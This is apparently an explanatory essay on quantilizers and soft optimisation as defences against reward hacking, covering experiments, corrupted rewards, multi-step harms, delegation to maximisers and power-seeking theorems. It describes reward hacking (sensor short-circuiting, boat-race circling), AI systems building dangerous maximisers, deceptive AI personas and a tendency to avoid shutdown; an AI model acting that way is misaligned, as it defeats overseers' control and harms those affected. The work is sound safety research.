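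In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a system against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their bound on the improvement is tighter than the earlier one but becomes positive at the same correlations, so the thresholds above don't change. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's across five environments. Neither bound covers behaviour that the base policy never shows, because a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't constrain the true reward of that behaviour, which could be arbitrarily bad.

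### Three games with a flawed score

Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard reinforcement learning problems, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each problem had a proxy score that was visible to the system and a true score that was hidden from it. Carey published the results in a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR 2019 research conference.

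| Game | Proxy | True goal | Recorded human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Get over the right-hand hill quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself. He and a student volunteer produced the Hopper games in about four hours, though the numbers he gives for the two players add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from a public dataset.

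To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those games. He trained the imitator the same way on all of the games. For the maximiser, he used a conventional reinforcement learner trained on the proxy.

The learner got a high proxy score and a low true score in all three games. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill without going on to the finish, its hopper leaned forward and fell over, and its pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers got better true scores than the learner in every game.

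The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the one with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, since imitation was one of the baselines. The paper also gives the range of q that Carey tested as 0.125 to 0.5, but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the only quantilizer that clearly beat the imitator is outside the stated range.

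The pattern of results doesn't match the theory either. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one game where hidden reward has a ceiling, because the best a player can do is avoid the penalty. It had no guarantee in Hopper, but the proxy there, forward lean, happened to be a good one for people. Human players whose hoppers leaned more also tended to do better, so the games with the most lean were good ones to copy.

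These experiments are a weak test of the guarantee because the trained systems only approximated quantilizers. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not reliably raise even the proxy score, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce the selected games. The top 1% of 380 games is about four, which is very little training data. In Hopper, the system averaged the movements its network predicted for each joint, whereas a true quantilizer would have sampled one. If half of the selected players push a joint forwards and half push it back, the average is no push, which none of the players chose.

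The experiments show that maximising a plausible proxy can fail badly in simple settings, and that copying selected human games avoids the failure. However, copying all the human games also avoids it, and only the Hopper results give any evidence that the selection helped.

### A tile with a false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* deals with a different kind of error, in which the reward signal itself is wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

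The paper first proves that no agent can cope with such errors without some assumption about them. For any world, there is a mirror world that looks exactly the same to the agent but has the good and bad states swapped, so whatever the agent gains in one it loses in the other.

The paper then assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that high rewards are common, and that at most a fraction ε of states give a false reading. Its quantilising agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If δ is set to 1 − √ε, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

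$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. A conventional learner can have a shortfall close to 1 under the same assumptions, because it will settle in a corrupt state if that state has the highest reading.

Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, this agent has no trusted base distribution and gives every high-reward state the same chance. It also selects by a minimum reward, whereas Taylor's rule selects by a share of base probability. Suppose one of a hundred buttons leads to a good room and the rest lead to a room where a broken sensor shows a slightly higher reward. The paper's agent chooses between the two rooms, so it gets the good one half the time. Taylor's quantilizer, with an even base distribution over the buttons, would almost always end up in the room with the broken sensor. If the base distribution instead came from careful people who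 nearly always press the right button, it would reach the good room much more than half the time.

The guarantee also depends on how many states are corrupt, whereas Taylor's depends on how much harm the base distribution does. This difference matters when a few harms are enormous. If the outcomes in the stock-market example were rescaled to run from 0 for the crash to 1 for the best trade, a shortfall of 0.06 would be worth about $3 billion. The agent also visits every state before choosing one. This is harmless in a simulation, but in the real market the agent would have to cause the crash to learn its reward.

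In the experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four of them were goals with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average observed and true rewards, in that order, over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a conventional reinforcement learner, and softmax is a version that chooses actions more randomly.

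| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

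Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but usually received far more true reward. Softmax did little better than Q-learning, so randomness alone is not enough.

Most of these figures follow from the agent's definition. All three values of δ admit the goals and the corrupt tile and exclude the empty tiles. With one, two and four goals, the agent should therefore land on the corrupt tile one time in two, three and five, respectively, for an expected true reward of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72. The results for two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, the true reward falls to 0.133 and 0.049 at the higher thresholds, which the definition doesn't explain.

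The averages also don't show how much individual runs vary. An agent that behaves as defined stays on its chosen tile permanently, so it gets either 0.9 or nothing. Even with four goals, it would get nothing in a fifth of runs.

How well the method would work elsewhere depends on the ratio of good options to corrupt ones, which the experimenters set here. The paper suggests that a boat-racing game would suit it. In that game, a learner had found that circling to hit the same targets scored about 20% more than winning the race. A quantilising agent that gave up that 20% could choose from a wide range of winning strategies. An agent that can take control of its own reward signal might have to give up much more, because that control could bring far more reward than it could earn honestly.

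## Where the base distribution comes from, and how much it limits ability

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends entirely on its base distribution, because the 1/q bound only limits how much worse the quantilizer can do than that base. MIRI cautioned in its announcement of Taylor's paper that quantilization "depends strongly" on how designers specify the base.

Much of the system's ability also comes from the base. Suppose a humanoid robot has to make coffee. If the base is random motor commands, nearly every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be astronomically small for it to succeed. But if the base is people steering the robot by joystick, and they succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer can sample from the better half of their successes. A base that gives every outcome the same probability is convenient for proofs, and *Parametrically Retargetable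 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses one in its analysis of quantilization. It would be a poor base for a real system, because q would have to be tiny, which makes the 1/q bound almost useless.

### Recorded actions and learned imitators

The most direct source of a base distribution is a record of actions people have taken, and the designers can check what happened after each one. However, a record of n actions can't support a q much below 1/n, because at about that level the system just repeats the best entry. Old actions may also not suit new circumstances. For example, a share that was a bargain last year may be overpriced today.

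A model that predicts people's actions can propose any number of new actions for new circumstances. The quantilizer's guarantee is then relative to the model rather than to the people, and the two can differ badly on rare actions. Suppose careful traders would never engineer a crash, but the model has limited data and gives that action a probability of 1 in 10,000. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer could engineer a crash up to 10% of the time without violating its bound.

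*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this problem in a related method that penalises a system for its KL divergence from a base policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The base policy the paper considers is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about a person, weighted by their plausibility. Staying close to this imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person, because the imitator assigns some probability to anything it hasn't yet ruled out. The paper describes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

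Its remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2022. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible hypothesis gives it. For example, suppose three hypotheses about a trader put the probability of a hedged portfolio at 40%, 30% and 20%, and the probability of a crash at 1%, 0.01% and zero. The imitator gives the portfolio 20% and the crash zero. Its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it declines to act and asks for help. The paper proves that, with a cautious enough setting, a KL penalty towards this imitator constrains the system at least as tightly as one towards the person.

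The idea carries over to quantilizers. If ν(a), the pessimistic probability of action a, never exceeds γ(a), the person's real probability of taking it, then

$$Q_q(a) \;\le\; \frac{\nu(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

and the original bound holds relative to the person. This requires an accurate hypothesis about the person to be among those the imitator considers. Without an assumption of that kind, as Demski and Garrabrant note, Bayesian learning offers little guarantee that a system will learn to select actions well. Asking for help also has a price. The imitator would tend to ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where its hypotheses disagree, and those may be the ones where people most want a machine's help.

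### When the predictor is too good

A very accurate predictor causes the opposite difficulty. If it can predict a person's action with near certainty, its distribution leaves a quantilizer little to select from. If it gives one action a probability of 99.9%, for example, a 0.1-quantilizer will take that action at least 99% of the time. A 0.001-quantilizer might always take something else, but the last 0.1% of the distribution probably reflects the model's errors more than the person's habits.

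The person could act unpredictably on purpose, but would then need a sensible way to randomise, which is the original problem. A better reply is that people often fail to carry out a plan because it never occurred to them, rather than because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore ask the predictor what the person would have done if the options had been in a different order, the room slightly warmer, or a random word on their mind. Combining these predictions gives a more varied base distribution, but it can also give a worse one. For example, someone in a warmer room is more likely to leave their jacket behind, which is a mistake if it's cold outside. The designers would have to find details that affect what people think of without affecting what they ought to do, and these would differ from task to task.

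They could instead predict a random member of a group of careful people, but the group's least careful member would then also contribute to the base distribution. Another option uses no model of people and gives each action a base probability that falls as the action's estimated impact on the world rises. The system would then be only as safe as its impact estimates are accurate.

### Prompting a generative model

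*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests training a generative model, such as a language model, on human writing and prompting it with the start of a text in which a good person describes how they intend to accomplish a task. The model can continue the same prompt in many different ways, and these continuations form the base distribution.

A prompt like this doesn't ensure that the imagined author is good. Many people wrongly think they are good, and their plans would fit the prompt equally well. The typical author also isn't especially capable. Jermyn therefore considers asking for someone "good and extremely capable", which should produce the best human performance but increases the chance of a bad outcome. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

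The prompt also selects among outputs, which weakens the guarantee. If a fraction p of the original distribution fits the added description, restricting the model to that fraction can make an output up to 1/p times as likely, and quantilizing afterwards can multiply this by up to 1/q. Asking for a one-in-a-thousand biologist and then setting q = 0.001 could make a harmful plan a million times as likely as it was among ordinary good people, unless capable people are also more careful.

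Jermyn sees a further danger in strong selection. With many samples, the model might write as a biologist more capable than any now alive, or as a real biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good biologist. Such an author would be improbable under the base distribution, but its plans might score extremely well. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

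A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a base distribution, not to make generative models safer. The commenter said this applies when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, but was more worried that the training distribution would be unsafe. That seems the more serious problem for a model trained on the internet, which includes text by criminals and by novelists who write about catastrophes.

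Another commenter suggested repeatedly training the model on its own outputs, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist would gradually improve and nobody would need to ask for an extraordinary one. Jermyn granted that this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but he thought there could be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous system. Gradual improvement doesn't give a better bound either. If each round keeps the better half of the outputs and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, twenty rounds can make an output about a million times as likely as it was originally, the same as a single selection at q = one in a million.

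### How much commoner success must be than disaster

These concerns come down to two probabilities. Let s be the base probability of a plan that accomplishes the task safely, and h the base probability of a harmful plan that scores at least as well. For a good chance of success, the designers must set q near s. At q = s, if the harmful plans score highest and h is less than s, the quantilizer picks one with probability

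$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{h}{s}$$

and otherwise succeeds. If s is one in a million and h is one in a billion, the probability of harm is 0.1%. If h is one in ten million, it is 10%. An earlier section chose q according to how much expected cost the designers could accept, but here the difficulty of the task largely dictates it.

The table shows how other values of q would do when s is one in a million and h is one in ten million.

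| q | Safe success | Harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A larger q makes each attempt safer but reduces its chance of success by about the same proportion. Designers who used q = 1 in 100,000 and kept trying until they succeeded would still have about a 9% chance of causing harm first. Making q smaller than s is worse, because the harmful plans then make up a larger share of the selection. A quantilizer therefore helps only if successful plans are much more common in the base distribution than disastrous plans that score highly.

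Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, considers the case in which most of the plans that meet a specification such as "cure cancer" are unsafe. In the notation above, h is then greater than s, and a quantilizer is not enough. Whether this is true of a real task depends on the base distribution. Most cancer-curing plans might be murderous if the base were random strategies, but human researchers overwhelmingly propose laboratory work and clinical trials. However, very few of their proposals would cure cancer, and the successful ones have to outnumber the disasters.

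There is no direct way to estimate s for a task nobody has accomplished. Estimating h is no easier. Reviewers would need to examine about three billion sampled plans and find no harmful ones to show with 95% confidence that h is below one in a billion.

Designers can improve the ratio by penalising the harms they know about, which lowers the scores of harmful plans. They can also make safe success more common by choosing an easier task or preparing the surroundings. For example, they could ask a system for one paperclip, give it steel and the tools to bend it, and award no extra score for a second paperclip. If half of the base plans then succeeded safely, and h were still one in a billion, the probability of harm would be about two in a billion. The method works best on tasks that people can already do fairly well.

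Difficult tasks also take a lot of computation. If s is one in a million, the system must draw about a million samples on average to find one safe success. Jermyn thinks developers would probably gain more ability by spending the money on a bigger model trained for longer. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, which would spread the computation over many uses, but the second model would add its own errors, as the networks in Carey's experiments did.

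### Whether a quantilizer is just a maximiser with few bits

The strength of selection is commonly measured in bits, each of which halves the set of options. A quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits, which is one bit at q = 0.5 and about 20 at q = one in a million. Critics can object that a quantilizer is therefore equivalent to a maximiser limited to about log₂(1/q) bits of output.

In a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so one will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries. A maximiser can pick out that strategy by stating its number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so it can do as well as the quantilizer.

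For the other half, suppose that the base gives any strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least about 1 in 2ⁿ, as a random string of computer code would. Everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base is then at least as good as the best such strategy. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as a maximiser with n bits of output. Both halves hold up to a fixed number of extra bits. Safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and mostly found this unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilization offers nothing new.

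But the second half assumes a base in which every short description is fairly common. A base of human actions doesn't fit this assumption, because careful people almost never write destructive computer programs, even short ones. How much harm a bit can do depends on the options. If they are to launch a missile or not, one bit is enough for a disaster. The 0.25-quantilizer in the coffee example uses two bits, but only to choose among roughly four human attempts at making coffee.

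The equivalence also concerns only how well the chosen strategies score. A maximiser behind a narrow output channel may still search for other ways to affect the world, such as exploiting a fault in its hardware, whereas a system that only draws samples and ranks them does not.

The objection is more convincing as a point about ability. A measure of intelligence by Vanessa Kosoy is based on how small a proportion of random policies would do at least as well as the one being measured. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, observes that −log q matches this measure if the random policies come from the base. He offers the rough intuition that a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns readers not to trust it too far. By the same rough estimate, matching the most capable of eight billion people would take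 about 33 bits of selection, and the system's expected harm could then be up to eight billion times that of the base.

### Discarding the top of the distribution

In the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair proposed discarding the highest scores, for example by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This gains nothing against the adversary in the optimality theorem, but it can help designers who know something about where the proxy fails.

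Suppose s is one in a million and h is one in ten million. If every harmful plan outscores every safe one, the designers can remove the harm entirely by discarding the top one in ten million and sampling from the plans just below. If the harmful plans are spread evenly among the successful ones, they make up 9% of any slice, so discarding the top does not reduce the risk.

One commenter who replied to Altair's question thought the cut-off suited tasks like stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and the disasters are at the 99.99th. The commenter was less hopeful about curing cancer, because a plan that works would be far outside the normal range of human behaviour, and a cut-off strict enough to exclude strange plans would probably exclude that one too.

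Designers who knew exactly how the proxy's errors were distributed could calculate the expected true value at each score and take the best action, without a rule of thumb or any randomness. *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through examples. In one, the scores of some actions are much noisier than those of others. Actions with moderate scores then have the highest expected true value. An extreme score is mostly a sign of noise, so the expected true value of an action with such a score falls back towards the average.

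The expected true value doesn't always fall at high scores. In another set of examples, it stopped rising with the score only when the errors' tails were heavier than the true values' and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's. With lighter-tailed errors, cutting off the top would remove the best actions. When the errors came from several sources with different averages, the expected true value rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased, so a cut-off at the top would miss the bad stretches lower down.

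All these calculations rely on correct beliefs about the errors. If the beliefs are wrong, the system is maximising another flawed proxy, and the team found that Goodhart's law can apply again. The team had come to see soft optimisation, meaning any method that deliberately stops short of maximising, as a possible way to cope with such mistakes.

### Setting the strength from the proxy's known error

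Gillen proposes measuring how reliable the proxy is and using that to set how hard the system optimises. He objects to choosing q from a limit on expected cost, because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. But they can test a proxy on examples they kept out of its training.

His proxy doesn't give each action a single score. It gives a probability distribution, φ, over how good the action might be, so it can be confident about familiar actions and vague about strange ones. Its error on an action is large when it gave little probability to the action's true value, U*(a). Suppose testing shows that the average error under the base distribution is at most B:

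$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\left[-\log \varphi\big(U^*(a) \mid a\big)\right] \le B$$

Now let the system choose actions from some other distribution, p, that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. After adding a constant C that is large enough to keep the error from being negative, the usual argument applies, and the average error under p satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log \varphi\big(U^*(a) \mid a\big)\right] + C \;\le\; \frac{B + C}{q}$$

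Many possible true utility functions are compatible with this limit. Call the set of them G(p). The system chooses the distribution with the best average value under the least favourable of them:

$$p^* = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\; \min_{V \in G(p)} \mathbb{E}_{p}[V(a)]$$

Stronger selection leads to higher-scoring actions but also increases G(p), which makes the worst case worse. The best p balances these two effects and determines q. In Gillen's toy examples, the result is often an ordinary quantilizer. The method leaves out the highest-scoring actions only when there is evidence that the proxy is too noisy among them.

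Under the simpler limit, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most k/q, so the proxy's quality restricts the system's strength. If the proxy becomes ten times as accurate, reducing k from 0.01 to 0.001, q can fall from 0.1 to 0.01 for the same maximum loss. This adds only about 3.3 bits of selection.

This makes the method demanding for hard tasks. Test examples can cover only outcomes that people can judge, and a few thousand examples provide little evidence about one-in-a-million actions. If B accurately reflects that ignorance, the system will select only weakly. Gillen acknowledges that people will be tempted to bypass this limit on ability, but he hopes they will be slightly less tempted to adjust a q derived from theory than one set by hand.

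A commenter on Gillen's post doubted how much the optimality result establishes, arguing that almost any method of restraining a system is optimal for some worst-case problem. The commenter thought the important question was which worst case resembles the mistakes designers make in practice. Gillen agreed, and argued that his worst case does, because planning for it guards against selecting actions that the proxy overrates, and because it starts from a limit that designers can measure. But that measurement is an average over the base distribution, so it gives no information about actions the base never produces.

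## What happens over many decisions, and when a quantilizer delegates

The 1/q bound covers a single choice, but a working trading system would make thousands. Whether the bound still holds depends on how the harm from one decision relates to the others. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in settings such as repeated games, in which an agent faces one choice after another.

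### Separate harms and coordinated harms

If the cost of each step depends on that step alone, the bound survives. Each step's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's, so the same is true of the total over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c_t] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c_t]$$

Suppose a careful trader makes 1,000 unconnected decisions, each with an expected cost to others of $50,000. The trader's expected total is $50 million, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most $500 million. Both figures grow with the number of decisions, but the quantilizer's limit stays at ten times the trader's total.

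Many serious harms instead require a series of individually harmless actions. Suppose the trader has a 1% chance each day of spending all the available money on tin. One such purchase does little, but ten in a row would corner the market and ruin every manufacturer that needs tin. The base probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

A system that quantilizes every day can multiply the probability of each purchase by 1/q, so for the whole series

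$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} Q_q(a_t) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\gamma(a_t)$$

With q = 0.01 and ten days, the factor is 10²⁰, which is just enough to make the harm certain. This happens if buying tin is the top-ranked action every day, as it may well be for a system that looks ahead. On day ten, after nine purchases, one more completes the corner and earns a fortune. On day nine, the system can predict that it will buy tin the next day, so the ninth purchase leads to the same fortune. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Each choice respects its own bound, and an inspector who looked at any one day would see a purchase that traders make about once in a hundred days.

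The system could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-day plans. The plan to buy tin every day has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, and a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that by a factor of at most 100, to 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing the ten days into a few shorter plans gives intermediate results.

| What the system chooses (q = 0.01) | Number of choices | Highest possible probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
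| One ten-day plan | 1 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Five-day plans | 2 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Two-day plans | 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Single days | 10 | 1 |

Designers could also keep the daily choices and select less strongly each time. To limit the overall factor to 100 over ten days, they would need a daily q of about 0.63, which discards the worst 37% of the base distribution. Over 1,000 days, the system could discard only the worst 0.5% each day, which is close to plain imitation.

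### What choosing whole plans costs

Choosing whole plans limits good series of actions as much as bad ones. Suppose a harmless and very profitable strategy also needs an action with a 1% probability on each of ten days. A system that quantilizes daily could find it with about 100 draws a day, or 1,000 in all. A system that chooses whole plans would need about 10²⁰ draws and a q of about 10⁻²⁰, which would also let it find the tin plan. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of draws, so one selection of 66 bits is infeasible even though ten separate selections of 6.6 bits are easy.

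A ten-day plan also has to be a strategy that specifies a response to whatever happens, rather than a fixed list of purchases, because prices will move in the meantime. People seldom write such strategies down, so designers would probably have to simulate both the trader and the market, and any error in the simulated market would distort the scores. If the system chooses a new plan every ten days, consecutive plans can still combine to cause a harm that neither could cause alone, and the factors multiply again. Full protection would therefore require a single choice for the system's whole working life.

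A less demanding approach is to plan only a few steps at a time and score each plan on its short-term results. A chess program could look for a few moves that lead to a position its user would consider good but would need luck to reach. Repeating this throughout the game should produce much better play than the user's, though worse than an unrestricted program's. In the trading example, the distant profit from cornering the market would no longer raise the score of the first tin purchase.

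The formal bound is no better, however, because the factors can still multiply. Safety now depends on the user's judgement of each intermediate position. A strong chess program analyses positions far better than its user does, so the user may have misjudged many of the moves that both rate highly.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control (2018) gives one bound for a long run of connected decisions. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s) for each state s, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its present state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Step n is weighted in proportion to λⁿ for some λ below 1, so later steps count for less.

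Z_π(s) is the share of time, weighted in this way, that policy π spends in state s. Each state has a hidden penalty, never negative, which the system incurs whenever it is in that state. The designers have a reference policy σ, such as the behaviour of careful people, and assume that its expected penalty is at most 1. A number η converts penalties into units of reward, so it plays the role that k played for single choices.

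As before, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the system has departed most from the base, which here means the state whose share of time has risen by the largest factor. A quantilal policy therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns most of its reward at the loading dock, and the people steering it keep it there 2% of the time. A policy that spends 20% of its time there has a ratio of at least 10. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.01, the guarantee subtracts at least 0.1 from the average reward, compared with 0.01 for imitation. The extra time at the dock is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than the difference. A policy that enters a state the reference policy never visits has no guarantee, because the penalty there could be any size.

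The largest ratio corresponds to 1/q, but it applies once to the whole run, whereas daily quantilizing multiplies in a new factor each day. A quantilal policy doesn't simply sample from a top fraction of the base, as an ordinary quantilizer does, because it can't divide its time among the states freely. A robot, for example, must drive to the next dock before it can load there.

The guarantee assumes cost independence, meaning that the penalty for a state is the same whatever comes before or after it, and that the penalties add up. This is weaker than Taylor's assumption of unconnected games, because earlier actions may affect which states arise later. In the tin example, the assumption holds if the state records how much tin the system owns. Traders are almost never in the state of owning nearly all the tin, so the policy can't spend much time there without a huge ratio. If the state records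 only today's price, the harm depends on history that the model leaves out, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The designers could include the full history in the state, but with 100 possible actions a day there are 10²⁰ histories after ten days.

The calculation is manageable for smaller problems. Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can find the guaranteed value exactly, and a suitable policy to any desired accuracy, in polynomial time, which means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The same is true for ordinary optimal policies. A follow-up, *computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds the policy exactly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints.

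The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for each state and action, the share of time φ(s,a) that the system spends in state s and takes action a. The program maximises V subject to

$$V \;\le\; \sum_{t,b} R(t)\,\varphi(t,b) \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\sum_a \varphi(s,a)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

for every state s that the reference policy visits. One constraint per state is enough, because the worst penalty always falls on a single state. The remaining constraints make φ possible in practice. The shares can't be negative, must add up to 1, must be zero in states the reference policy never visits, and must match the rate at which the system arrives in each state. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability

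$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)}{\sum_b \varphi(s,b)}$$

This policy needs no memory of earlier states, but it generally has to randomise, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. It can also depend on the starting state, which affects which penalties are consistent with the designers' assumption.

The designers must know how the world responds to each action and how much time the reference policy spends in each state. Kosoy left for later work the problem of learning how an unknown world responds. The states that people rarely enter matter most and are the hardest to measure. If the reference policy spends a billionth of its time in a dangerous state but the designers estimate a millionth, the quantilizing policy may spend up to a thousand times as long there as the intended limit allows.

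### Delegating to a maximiser

A satisficer may reach its threshold by building a maximiser, which would defeat the purpose of satisficing. Taylor argues that building a maximiser is an action like any other, so a quantilizer does it only if the base distribution includes that action.

MIRI writes that a quantilizer that considers delegation "bizarre" will avoid it, but the bound only guarantees that delegation stays rare. If the people behind the base distribution launch a powerful maximiser in one decision in a billion, a 0.001-quantilizer does so in at most one in a million. It may well reach that limit, since launching one would probably score extremely well on the proxy.

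The reply is weaker when building the maximiser takes many steps. Writing search programs, renting computers and leaving software running overnight are all ordinary things for programmers to do. A system that quantilizes each step could therefore build a maximiser the same way it cornered the tin market. Limiting the probability of that outcome would require quantilizing whole plans, or using a model whose states include how far the construction has progressed.

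Some delegation is already common in the base distribution. Traders start optimisation programs every morning, and a quantilizer that imitates them will too. But the bound makes it unlikely that the quantilizer will start a program far more dangerous than the ones people start.

### Successors

Demski and Garrabrant raise the related objection that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. They treat this as part of robust delegation, the problem of making a more intelligent successor that will not use its intelligence against its maker's goals. The maker decides exactly what to build, but the successor is more capable than the maker once it is built.

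A maximiser has a reason to build other maximisers with the same utility function, because they will score well on it. A quantilizer also ranks possible successors by proxy utility, and nothing in its rule favours one that limits its own optimisation. Suppose its base distribution comes from engineers who build a new agent in 2% of their decisions, half of them maximisers and half quantilizers. If building a maximiser has the highest expected proxy utility, a 0.01-quantilizer does so every time. This makes the action 100 times as likely as it was for the engineers, the maximum the bound allows.

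This doesn't contradict Taylor's reply, which applies only where people rarely delegate. The objection is most serious when the quantilizer's job is to design AI systems. The bound still limits the quantilizer's harm relative to the engineers', and the harm from building a successor includes any harm the successor later causes. If one in a hundred of these maximisers is dangerous, the engineers build a dangerous one in one decision out of 10,000, and the quantilizer does so in one out of 100.

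Even a successor that quantilizes can weaken the limit. If each new system uses its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution, the factors multiply, as they do when a model trains repeatedly on its own best outputs.

Designers could exclude building agents from the base distribution, or score it as a harm, but this would miss some cases because delegation can be accidental. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search may turn up something that is itself an optimiser, with an incentive to look aligned. They also describe an agent that creates a sub-agent solely to make money, which then suggests plans that look harmless and profitable but destroy the world. A quantilizer that used such a component to forecast prices or propose strategies would have delegated part of its decision without ranking delegation as an action.

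### Power-seeking with a uniform base

A quantilizer might also seek power without building anything. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a result about this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats it. The result applies for any q above 0 and up to 1, as long as the base distribution is uniform over a finite set of outcomes.

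To state the simplest case, let A be one outcome, such as being switched off, and let B be a set of n other outcomes, such as the different things the system could do if it stayed on. Take any utility function u and form all its variants by reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes. Let f(X | v) be the probability that the quantilizer ends up in X when its utility function is v. Then

$$\#\{v : f(B \mid v) > f(A \mid v)\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{v : f(A \mid v) > f(B \mid v)\}$$

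where # counts variants. At least n times as many variants favour staying on as favour being switched off.

In the proof, if the quantilizer favours A under some variant, swapping A's utility with that of an outcome in B also swaps their probabilities, so the quantilizer now favours B. Swapping with each of the n outcomes produces a different variant. A procedure whose choices can be redirected in this way is "retargetable". Turner's forum post *parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek* lists other retargetable designs, including maximisers, minimisers and satisficers. Earlier theorems assumed optimal behaviour, and the new one shows that such tendencies don't require it.

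*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player can either die to a ghost immediately or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Three different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The count for a quantilizer with a uniform base is as follows.

| q | Variants favouring survival | Variants favouring death | Ties |
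|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (same as a maximiser) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 (same as the base) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

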